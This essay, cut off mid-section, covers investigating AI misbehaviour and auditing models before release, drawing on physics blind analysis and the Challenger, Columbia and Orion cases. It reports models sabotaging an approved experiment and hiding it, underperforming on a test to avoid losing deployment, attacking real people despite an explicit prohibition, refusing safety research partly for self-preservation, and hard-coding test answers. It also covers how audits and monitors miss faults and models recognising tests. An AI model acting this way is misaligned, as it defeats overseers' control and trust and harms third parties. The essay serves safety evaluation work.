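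The dispute began with a maths test on which OpenAI's o3 model did badly on purpose. A document told the model that if it scored above 50%, it would not be deployed and would lose its knowledge of arithmetic. Investigators had found that DeepSeek R1 often read this document as an instruction to do badly. When they made the user's wishes clearer, without telling R1 to do its best, it stopped failing on purpose. The same changes worked on o3, so they concluded that confusion explained almost all of its behaviour too.

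A researcher who had worked on earlier tests of o3 disagreed. In those tests, o3 did badly on purpose when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when the consequences were unrelated to either. If o3 had taken any stated consequence as a hint about what the user wanted, it should have failed on purpose in both situations. The investigators suggested that the opening of the prompt, which mentioned deployment, might have caused the difference. The researcher then produced results from prompts without that opening, and the difference remained in many of them.

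The investigators admitted that they had worded their conclusion about o3 too strongly, and accepted that the new results answered this objection. They still doubted that there was strong evidence that o3 was trying to protect its deployment. The researcher claimed only that this motive explained part of the behaviour, so the two sides disagreed less than it first seemed.

The researcher also argued that some combination of changes to a prompt will almost always make bad behaviour disappear. The investigators replied that they had not searched for one, because they had developed their changes on R1 and then applied them to o3 without adjustment. This makes a lucky result less likely, but it doesn't show that confusion was the only cause. A model might already tend towards the behaviour and act on that tendency only when an unclear instruction seems to permit it. Clarifying the instruction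 would then stop the behaviour too.

A later investigation of Claude Mythos 5 supports this concern. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, the model tried to attack real people unconnected to the test, and described them as part of the simulation. UK AISI said in its first statement that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and that this alone warranted attention. The obvious benign explanation was that the model had mistaken real people for simulated ones.

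Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue in a safe simulation, and separately asked it about the target.

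After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But it continued the attack in every run, even after all 16 additions, so a lack of information cannot explain the behaviour. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, 95% confidence interval about 3% to 31%).

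If the investigators had tested only the explicit instruction, they would have seen the rate fall from 100% to 12% and might have concluded that Mythos 5 had been unsure what the test allowed. A clear instruction can also stop a model that already knows it is causing harm, so a developer should run one experiment that corrects the supposed misunderstanding and another that forbids the action.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about whether the target was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the target was an AI because the person's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also use. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, whereas ordinary errors should sometimes have supported the conclusion that it was real. Mythos 5 also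 made more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and think it most likely comes from a drive to complete the assigned task. If they are right, the model's behaviour was neither an innocent mistake nor evidence of a wish to hurt people. Five other models also often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, including Mythos 5.

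A developer may also have its own reasons to prefer the milder explanation. Anthropic at first treated its cybersecurity incidents mainly as operational failures, but later signed an agreement for METR to investigate them independently. METR has at least eight weeks and access to transcripts and employees, who may share confidential information.

### Evidence that would decide between them

Neither side can settle the matter with a single experiment, but the two explanations often predict different results:

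| Test | If the model was confused | If it acted knowingly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the facts without forbidding the action | The behaviour stops | It continues |
| Ask about the same facts separately | The model makes the same error | It answers correctly but still acts |
| Change what the model stands to gain or lose | Little effect if the instructions are equally clear | The rate follows the stakes |
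| Give it a chance to hide the action | It hides no more than after honest work | It hides more |

The third test works best across many situations and models. UK AISI has used it to study 12 factors that might lead models to take unauthorised actions. Six are "strategic", meaning they should matter if a model is trying to preserve itself or gain resources, and six are not. UK AISI varies the factors independently to estimate the effect of each. If the strategic factors had a consistent effect, confusion alone would not explain the behaviour well. The case for a harmful aim would be weaker if only the other six mattered.

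Lynch and colleagues describe a case where several kinds of evidence agreed. In a simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that its team had approved. It wrote in its reasoning that people would notice if it cancelled the experiment and would probably restart it, so it secretly made a change that kept the experiment from working. It then reported a normal result, and admitted the change only when the project leader asked specific questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Only one of the other 11 models interfered secretly, in a single run.

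Confusion about what the team wanted cannot explain that transcript. It is less certain how Gemini 3.1 Pro would behave outside a test. In 12 of the 20 runs, it wrote that it might be in a test, and it interfered secretly in 7 of those, compared with 4 of the other 8. With so few runs, this difference could easily be due to chance. A developer could get a clearer answer by repeating the scenario with more realistic tasks and checking whether the model still interferes secretly.

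## Testing whether the investigation could have found a serious fault

Model forensics starts with something a model has done. Before a release, developers also audit models for faults that nobody has noticed, and these audits often find nothing. A clean result is reassuring only if the audit would probably have found a serious fault had there been one. Particle physicists face the same problem, since most of their searches for new particles also find nothing.

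### Known signals and control samples

Before physicists look at their data, they calculate how large an effect must be for the experiment to detect it. Junk and Lyons explain that a negative result is worth publishing if the search was sensitive enough. Physicists check this sensitivity with a known signal. If the same analysis finds a familiar particle at the expected rate, it would probably have found a similar new one. Raymond Davis's test with known amounts of argon served the same purpose.

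A control sample guards against the opposite error. It is data in which the effect should be absent or very weak, such as collisions at an energy that doesn't produce the particle. If the analysis still finds a signal there, something else is causing it.

An audit of a model needs checks for both false alarms and missed faults. An auditor could pass the first check by approving every model, or the second by flagging every model, without providing any information.

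In Anthropic's simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, none of its eight production models carried out the attack. That result alone could have meant either that the models were safe or that the simulation was a poor test. But a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed scoring attacked in 38% of runs, so the simulation could expose at least one kind of misaligned model.

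### Hiding the result until the method is fixed

Physicists can also mislead themselves if they see the result while they are still choosing how to analyse the data. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, give the example of four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s, all about 17 km/s too low. A later review suggested as an explanation that investigators stop looking for errors once their result is close to the accepted value. The evidence is circumstantial, because the experiments could have shared an unknown error.

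Small choices can add up to a large effect. Suppose physicists start with 2,500 events and apply ten selection rules, each of which should keep 90% of them. About 870 events should remain. If their adjustments make each rule keep 1% more events than it should, about 90 extra events remain, a false signal of 3 sigma.

Blind analysis prevents this by hiding the result until the method is fixed. In 1932, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass with an apparatus that needed an angle of about 340 degrees. He asked his machinist to make the angle only approximately that size, so he could not calculate the ratio until he measured the angle at the end. Today, physicists may hide the events in the region where a signal would appear, or have a computer add a secret number to the result. They agree beforehand to accept whatever they find when they reveal the events or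 subtract the number.

The best-known argument for blind analysis comes from a search for free quarks. Quarks have one or two thirds of an electron's charge, and physicists believe they exist only inside larger particles. Almost all searches for free quarks failed, including those in moon dust, ocean sludge and lobster shells. But a Stanford University group that included the physicist William Fairbank levitated tiny niobium balls and determined their charge from how they moved in an oscillating electric field. In 1981, the group reported 39 measurements, 14 of which showed the fractional charge of a quark.

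The physicists could see each run's resulting charge while they decided whether to keep the data and which corrections to apply. Luis Alvarez, another physicist, suggested that the computer add a hidden random number to the charge before anyone saw it. If a ball had a charge of 0.33 and the hidden number was 0.41, the physicists would see 0.74 and could not tell whether the run supported their claim. They would subtract the hidden number only after making all their decisions.

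Accounts of what happened next differ. According to Junk and Lyons, the experiment published no further results. But the Physics Today obituary *William M. Fairbank* (1991) lists a 1986 report that again found strong evidence of fractional charge. According to the lecture slides *Blind Analyses*, the group tried Alvarez's procedure on new data and the fractional charges did not reappear. The blog post *The Strange Story of Free Fractional Charge* (2013) describes the blind results as inconclusive and adds that students had set up the apparatus incorrectly.

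None of these accounts mentions a blind analysis that confirmed the fractional charges. However, if the apparatus was faulty, it might have missed real fractional charges, so the blind result would be weak evidence against the original claim. Blinding removes only the bias that comes from knowing the result, so it would not have revealed OPERA's loose cable.

Physicists who concentrate on a planned analysis can also miss something unexpected. One physicist told Klein and Roodman that his team had been looking for a decay of the pion (a short-lived particle) that they expected to be extremely rare. After hearing that a CERN experiment had found the decay to be about a hundred times more common than the earlier limit allowed, he looked again and found a signal that the team could have seen on the first day. Klein and Roodman suggest letting people explore part of the data freely. In an audit,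 staff could read some transcripts without a plan, then test their suspicions on the rest.

### Models with planted quirks

For AI models, a known signal can be a planted quirk, a hidden behaviour that researchers train into a test model to see whether investigators can find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while others depend on the situation. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

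For each behaviour, the team trained two models on 3,000 conversations that showed it and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained two more on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of these models readily admitted their behaviour when asked, so the team collected confessions and rewrote them to remove the admission. They then trained both models in each pair to imitate the rewritten answers. For one of the two, they also penalised the original confessions, which made it admit even less.

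An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the team counted a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
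| Write the openings of many replies and have the model finish them | 51.6% |
| Provide summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Push the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

The right tool could make the agent much more likely to find a quirk. In ordinary chat, it rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. When it had two of the models with this quirk write user messages, the models produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated people from different companies, and found the quirk in 15 of 16 runs with one model and 14 of 16 with the other.

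Success also depended heavily on how the team had planted the quirk. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents, but only about 31% on models trained on conversations. The hardest models were trained on conversations and then penalised for confessing, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on them.

### Where good tools failed to help

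A tool that can reveal useful evidence may still not help the agent find the quirk, sometimes because the agent doesn't use it. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had a tool for making the model continue plain text but had to write the prompts itself, it never used the tool.

Other tools distracted the agent. When it had summaries of automated test conversations, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. It became better at finding models that agree with users' mistakes, with successes rising from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, but for models that withhold information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 to 37 of 64. Pushing activations towards honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

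The agent also misinterpreted good evidence. One planted quirk made a model cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool that reads activations revealed features related to the input and output of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the summaries directly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

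A developer has to test the whole audit, including the people or agents who interpret the evidence, and not just whether a tool can reveal a fault.

### The UK institute's search for sabotage

AISI's investigation of Claude models before the release of Opus 4.5 shows how hard it is to interpret a clean result without a known signal. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of Opus 4.5 along with Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model had opportunities to sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company. They varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the model worked alone, and whether the research would change the model itself.

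An automated grader flagged a few cases of possible sabotage. People read a sample of these and judged them all to be false alarms, mostly because the model gave a reasonable justification for doing the task less well than it could have. The team confirmed no sabotage by any model, so they had no real examples to adjust the grader with, and nobody knows how much sabotage it would have missed. Test models trained to sabotage research could have provided such examples.

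The team also gave the models general research tasks, such as improving another model's mathematics, as something like a control sample for the safety research. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, sometimes because they considered self-preservation worth keeping, but they also refused some of the general tasks. One reason was that the AI model running the tests had instructions to look for misalignment and sometimes made harmless tasks sound worrying. It turned a task about improving mathematics into one about solving pupils' homework without teaching them anything. Without these instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but Opus 4.5 refused slightly more often.

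Sonnet 4.5 also refused a request outside the tests, to format some text for the team's own study, because the research involved deception. Frequent refusals make the absence of sabotage less informative, since a model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some kinds of research and only one kind of harm. Another problem was that models sometimes recognized the tests. Without written reasoning, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5%. With written reasoning, the rates were 17.1% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the team couldn't read its reasoning. AISI also warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of succeeding, so these tests might miss it.

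Developers can also decline such outside checks. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

### What a clean audit is worth

The value of a clean result depends on how often the audit misses serious faults and how often it approves sound models:

likelihood ratio of a clean result = (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

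Suppose, with invented rates, that an audit detects 60% of serious faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound models. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44. If the developer initially put the probability of a serious fault at 10%, the odds fall from 1 to 9 to about 0.44 to 9, a probability of just under 5%. With the same starting probability and false-alarm rate, other detection rates give:

| Detection rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Probability of a serious fault afterwards |
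|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 10% |
| 30% | 0.78 | 8% |
| 60% | 0.44 | 4.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1% |

If a model has a 10% chance of having a serious fault, a clean result from an audit that detects just over half of such faults lowers that chance only to about 5%. To lower it to 1%, the audit would have to detect about 92% of them.

AuditBench's success rates can't be used directly in this formula. Every model in it has a planted quirk, so it provides no false-alarm rate. The agent also made ten guesses each time, and an auditor who listed ten possible faults in every sound model would be of little use to a developer.

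Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested whether an agent could tell models fine-tuned for harmful purposes from models with harmless fine-tuning. The agent could inspect the training data and compare each fine-tuned model with the original. With the best set of tools, it detected 56.2% of the harmful models at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

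A clean result from this agent has a likelihood ratio of 0.438/0.99 ≈ 0.44, the same as in the invented example, although the false-alarm rate is ten times lower. The lower rate mainly makes a flag stronger evidence. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.562/0.01 ≈ 56, compared with 6 in the invented example, so it would raise a 10% suspicion to 86% instead of 40%.

These rates are less certain than they look. The false-alarm rate comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models, so the 1% rate represents one false alarm. If Egler and colleagues had set the threshold high enough to avoid that false alarm, the detection rate with the same tools would have fallen to 6.2%.

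Repeating an audit helps less than one might expect. If two audits with the invented rates were independent, two clean results would reduce the 10% suspicion to about 2%. But the 60% detection rate could mean that the audit always finds some kinds of fault and never finds the others. Repeating it would then find nothing more.

A developer could also make the mistake that Klein and Roodman describe, of stopping when the result looks right. Suppose the developer runs an audit up to three times, stops at the first clean result and reports only that one. If the model has a serious fault and each audit independently has a 60% chance of detecting it, the model still has a 78% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.6³). The developer can avoid this by fixing the number of audits in advance and reporting them all.

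### Whether planted quirks are easier to find

Planted quirks may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually train each test model on a single, clearly defined behaviour, which can leave unusually clear traces, and the investigators know that there is something to find. But Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to conceal the quirks, whereas many natural quirks are in plain view.

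They came across a natural quirk by accident. Some of their models kept going after an answer and wrote the user's next message. This happened in 20% of the 11,060 transcripts they checked, almost always in models whose training had penalised confessions. They traced it to a data error. In about 11% of the training examples for those models, the preferred answer was a user's message. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66% of responses to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. This quirk was easier to find than most of the planted ones.

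Natural faults that do serious harm can be much harder to find. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic compared two versions of the model. One had received training that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible instead of getting around a restriction. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because staff found it more usable. It now believes that leaving out the training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor alignment.

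The tests had not included the conditions that later brought out Mythos 5's reckless behaviour. Anthropic had never given a model a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting clues about whether the targets were real. In the incidents, the models also worked for 10 to 34 hours. An audit of short, solvable tasks would have had little chance of finding this fault, even if it reliably detected planted flattery.

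If planted quirks are easier to find than natural faults, a clean audit will seem more reassuring than it is. Suppose an audit detects 60% of planted quirks but only 30% of serious natural faults. A developer who thought there was a 10% chance of a serious fault and used the first rate would lower that estimate to under 5% after a clean audit, when the correct figure is 8%. If natural faults are easier to find, a clean audit will seem less reassuring than it is. Nobody has measured the difference for serious faults, so a developer should calculate the result with several detection rates.

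Developers can use past incidents to test an audit on natural faults. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's misleading reasoning from the transcript of its incident, the share of actions that a monitor flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. But there are few such incidents, and once a developer has adjusted its monitors to catch them, those incidents no longer show how well the monitors would detect something new.

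A developer can also plant quirks that resemble the fault it is worried about, and make some of them rare or dependent on unusual conditions. It can then mix these models with apparently sound ones and the model awaiting release, and give them all to auditors without saying which is which. The auditors should decide in advance what counts as a flag. The test needs a fair number of models to be useful. If the auditors found 12 of 20 planted quirks, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 36% to 81%. With a 10% false-alarm rate, a clean audit would then lower the estimated chance that the model has the fault from 10% to between 2% and 7%, even if planted quirks were exactly as hard to find as natural ones.

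## How spaceflight decides whether to fly with an unexplained fault

Even a good audit may leave a chance of a few per cent that a model has a serious fault, and the developer must then decide whether to release it. Physicists seldom have to make such a decision, because they can wait for more data. A space launch has a scheduled date, and the vehicle often has faults that nobody fully understands. Investigators have documented these decisions in detail, especially those that led to the loss of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with a crew of seven.

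### The O-rings on Challenger

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. But on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one ring to a depth of 1.3 mm. As more damage appeared, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

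The backup ring was also doubtful. A 1977 test had shown that the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing, which could stop the second ring from sealing. In December 1982, NASA reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so an official signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but extreme cases.

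After further damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. Based on this difference of about an eighth of a millimetre, NASA staff recorded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches". In 1985, gas got past the first ring in another joint and eroded the second. This time NASA imposed a launch constraint, but the commission found that the manager who imposed it, Lawrence Mulloy, also regularly waived it. The hearing record lists six flights for which NASA waived the constraint.

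Comparing all the earlier flights would have linked cold joints to hot gas reaching the rings between booster segments. In the commission's table, gas had reached the rings on all four flights with joints colder than 18°C, but on only 3 of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters engineers could examine. Part of this difference might have come from early 1984, when engineers raised the air pressure in the leak test, which probably blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. But among the 15 flights after that change, gas had still reached the rings on all four cold flights and only 2 of the 11 warmer ones. Chance alone would produce such a split about once in 90 tries. That figure overstates the evidence if someone picks temperature only after looking at many variables, but the pattern was still a good reason to test cold rings before flying with them.

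Challenger's joints were at about −1°C on the morning of its last launch, far colder than on any previous flight. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching, but they could not prove that the joints would fail, and managers overruled them. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch.

### The foam that hit Columbia

Foam insulated the shuttle's external fuel tank. The design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew, yet Columbia needed more than 300 new heat-resistant tiles because of debris damage on the first shuttle flight in 1981. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that most flights had shed foam and that shuttles came back with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. After the Challenger accident, a manager cited foam as an example of how well the programme handled risk.

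NASA had to solve any problem it classified as an "In-Flight Anomaly" before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the shuttle or its crew. In 1983, a large piece of foam came off the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near where the tank joined the shuttle. Staff repaired the tiles and closed the anomaly without correcting what caused the foam loss. After a similar loss in 1992, one office called the foam loss an "accepted risk" and another decided that it was not a safety issue. By 1993, staff were closing other foam anomalies as "in family", meaning that NASA had already experienced, analysed and understood the problem, although the causes of foam loss remained uncertain.

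In October 2002, a piece of foam about 30 cm long broke off the same ramp and damaged one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying this as an In-Flight Anomaly. Managers instead assigned an "action", a request to find the cause, and eventually set its deadline for after the next two flights. The rules therefore did not require anyone to discuss the foam at the readiness review for the second of these flights, Columbia's last. Classifying the foam loss as an anomaly could have delayed construction of the International Space Station.

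At the review for the first of the two flights, a manager argued that the ramp's design had not changed, although it had, and that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area, but its calculation left out three known losses and included the right-hand ramp, where no one had ever seen foam come off. The board counted seven losses from the left ramp, including Columbia's, in 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%. On 16 January 2003, foam from that ramp hit Columbia's left wing, and the shuttle broke up during its return on 1 February.

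### Why survival says little about safety

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how people gradually accept a departure from the design as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her explaining that she tested whether the Challenger launch was misconduct by looking for rule violations and examining the three most controversial cases in depth. She concluded that the decisions had followed NASA's rules, so better compliance alone would not have prevented them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) applied the same idea to both the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

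A safe landing is weak evidence that a fault is harmless. Suppose engineers are unsure whether a fault destroys one flight in 50 or none. Each safe flight multiplies the odds of the dangerous explanation by only 0.98. After 24 safe flights, the number the shuttle program had completed before Challenger was lost, the odds have fallen by only 38%.

By the 3/n rule, 112 safe flights are compatible with a disaster rate of up to 2.7%, or one flight in 37. Even this overstates the evidence that foam was safe, because only flights that lost foam from the ramp tested what such a loss could do. The manager's presentation mentioned three such losses, and at 95% confidence, three harmless losses are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 63% per loss.

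Counting safe landings also hides how close a flight came to disaster. In 1988, the shuttle Atlantis landed safely after debris from a booster knocked off one of its tiles. A thick aluminium plate happened to be under the missing tile, and the commander later said that the heat might otherwise have burned through.

### Rating each problem twice

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds robotic spacecraft, developed a way to keep the seriousness of a fault separate from how well engineers understand it. In the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports*, every report receives two ratings. The effect rating describes what the failure would have done in flight: 1 for a negligible effect, 2 for a significant one, and 3 for major damage to the mission or a catastrophic effect on safety. Engineers ignore any backups when they assign it. The other rating covers the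 cause and the correction:

| Cause and correction | Negligible effect (1) | Significant effect (2) | Major effect (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Cause known, correction verified | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| 2: Cause uncertain, correction considered effective | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| 3: Cause known, correction in doubt | No flag | **Red flag** | **Red flag** |
| 4: Cause uncertain, correction in doubt | No flag | **Red flag** | **Red flag** |

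The sum of the ratings does not determine whether a fault gets a red flag. A negligible fault with an unknown cause and a doubtful correction scores 1 + 4 = 5, the same as a significant fault with a known cause and a doubtful correction (2 + 3), but only the significant fault gets a red flag.

A mission can still launch with a red flag, but the project manager must sign the report, which has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The fault comes up again at the reviews before shipping and launch. Because fewer than 5% of reports are red flags, managers can examine each one. Goddard Space Flight Center's *Pre-Flight Problem/Failure Reporting Procedures* (1996) uses almost the same scales and forbids project managers to delegate the signature.

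The second row, where engineers have removed a symptom without knowing its cause, is the most debatable part of the scheme. Goddard Space Flight Center's *Guideline for Forming and Operating Failure Review Boards and Anomaly Review Boards* (2019) is stricter. It requires a red flag if the cause is unknown or uncorrected, if nothing beyond the first observation confirms the failure, or if engineers cannot reproduce the failure. This rule suits AI models better because retraining can make a model pass the standard tests while the fault remains.

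Engineers may also rate their own problem reports too leniently or inconsistently. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Problem/Failure Report Independent Review/Approval* describes a mission on which independent reviewers changed 25% of contractors' ratings. A quarter of the changed reports, or about 6% of all reports, involved significant or red-flag problems.

On these scales, the O-ring erosion would have been a red flag, since a leak could destroy the shuttle and no fix had stopped the damage. The debate about the second ring would not have affected the rating, because engineers ignore backups when they rate a fault. But the scheme would not necessarily have prevented either accident. Senior officials signed the O-ring waiver, and managers formally accepted the risk from foam. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), shuttle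 safety staff often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis. Requiring a signature is useful only if the signer has to give reasons that others can check.

### Orion's heat shield

More recently, NASA had to make a similar decision about Orion, the Artemis programme's capsule for taking astronauts to the Moon and back. Its heat shield is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as it absorbs heat. When Orion returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight, in December 2022, charred material was missing from the shield in more than 100 places. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) also reported unexpected melting in the bolts that had joined the capsule to its service module.

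NASA engineers examined about 200 samples of the shield and ran 121 heating tests. On Artemis I, the capsule dipped into the atmosphere, rose out of it and then descended again. Between the dip and the descent, the heating weakened, but the shield's Avcoat material stayed hot enough to produce gas. In most of the shield, the gas could not escape, so pressure built up until the material cracked.

The engineers had two good pieces of evidence for this explanation. They reproduced the cracking in the laboratory under the heating measured in flight, and the few parts of the real shield that let gas through had not cracked. They had missed the problem before Artemis I because they had tested the material at much higher heating rates. The extra heat formed a porous layer of char that let the gas escape, so the harsher tests were worse at revealing the fault.

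NASA decided to keep the same kind of shield for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts, but to change the return path so that Orion would enter more steeply and spend less time in the conditions that had trapped the gas. According to *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026), this shortened the distance the capsule could travel after entering the atmosphere from 4,800 to 1,775 nautical miles, making it harder to avoid bad weather at the landing site.

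NASA reported that its teams unanimously supported flying with the existing shield. An independent review team agreed about the cause. Its leader, Paul Hill, said in *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision* that a couple of members had at first strongly opposed flying the shield as built, but everyone eventually agreed on every conclusion. Some outside critics were not persuaded. One of the outside critics, Pope, told Scientific American that the mission would probably succeed, but the magazine reported continuing concern that NASA had neither changed the material nor tested it again without a crew. In January 2026, NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, spent half a day reviewing the findings with outside experts. He then expressed "full confidence" in the shield, according to *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026).

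Artemis II landed safely on 10 April 2026. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports 9 places with missing char on its heat shield, compared with 103 on Artemis I. In October, NASA (2026) concluded that the shield had performed as expected.

The safe landing alone does little to settle the dispute. If critics had put the chance of disaster at 5% and NASA had put it at 0.1%, a safe landing would be only about 5% more likely on NASA's estimate (0.999/0.95). The reduced damage is much better evidence. If trapped gas caused the cracking, a return path that trapped less gas should have reduced it, and the number of damaged places fell by 91%. NASA has flown each path only once, with a different shield each time, but the flight result agrees with the laboratory tests.

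Under the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's standard, the heat shield would still have deserved a red flag before Artemis II. Engineers knew the cause, but they had changed the flight conditions and not the material, and the standard gives a rating of 3 to a correction that leaves the basic cause in place. Starting with Artemis III, NASA plans to use Avcoat that lets more gas through.

### Applying these methods to model releases

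A developer can use the two ratings with little change. The goblins would get a 1 for effect, so they would not need a red flag even though their return in GPT-5.5 showed that the first correction had failed. To ignore backups, the developer would rate a quirk as if filters and monitors had failed to stop it, which is a sensible precaution when nobody knows what the monitors should look for.

Using the scales requires judging a fault's effect, which is often impossible with a new quirk. When testers felt that the GPT-4o update was "slightly off", nobody knew what damage it might do. A reviewer could rate an unknown effect as at least significant until there is evidence that it is negligible. Otherwise, the least investigated quirks could receive the lowest ratings.

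The burden of proof should also fall on those who want to release the model. Thiokol's engineers could not prove that cold O-rings would fail, but nobody had proved that they would work. Demanding proof that every quirk is safe would stop almost every release, so a developer could require it only for red flags. It should then make downgrading a red flag as difficult as accepting its risk. Otherwise, managers can avoid the requirement by relabeling the quirk, as NASA's managers did with Columbia's foam.

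Goddard's guideline allows the chair of an investigation to finish a report without full agreement, but asks the chair to invite minority reports and take them seriously. It also warns that boards working close to a launch face particular pressure to finish. A board that has not found the cause should say so clearly in its report and list the remaining explanations. A developer can do the same, and also ask dissenters what test would change their minds. An extra flight without a crew would have been expensive for NASA, but a developer can often run the equivalent test on a model in a few days.

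Other parts of the comparison are weaker. NASA cannot call back a capsule that has begun its return, but a developer that keeps a model's weights private can release it to a few users and withdraw it if something goes wrong. A fault in a model can also affect millions of users at once, rather than a single crew. And unlike a heat shield, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

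Developers can also learn more from a model's use than NASA could from a hundred shuttle flights, because a widely used model has millions of conversations a day. But they can learn little from ordinary conversations about how the model will behave when it starts working alone for hours with new tools, just as NASA could learn little from flights in mild weather about how O-rings would perform at −1°C.

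## Setting the threshold for a halt

A manager who signs a red flag accepts one particular risk, but the signature doesn't show how large a risk the manager would have refused. Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease and no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's formula for the probability of disease above which treatment does more good than harm. The same formula works for a halt if its terms are relabeled.

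### Deriving the rule

The formula needs four quantities:

- p is the probability that the quirk is a serious fault.
- L is the loss if the developer releases a model with that fault.
- d is the share of that loss that a halt would avert. It is less than 1 because the developer may fail to find the fault even after halting.
- C is the cost of the halt, including the benefits that users go without.

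The two choices then have these expected losses:

release: pL

halt: C + p(1 − d)L

Halting is better when pL > C + p(1 − d)L, which simplifies to:

p > C / (dL)

Only the ratio of L to C matters, so it is easiest to set C to 1 and measure L in multiples of C. In the medical version, C is the harm from the treatment, L is the harm from the untreated disease, and d is the share of L that treatment prevents.

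### One quirk from start to finish

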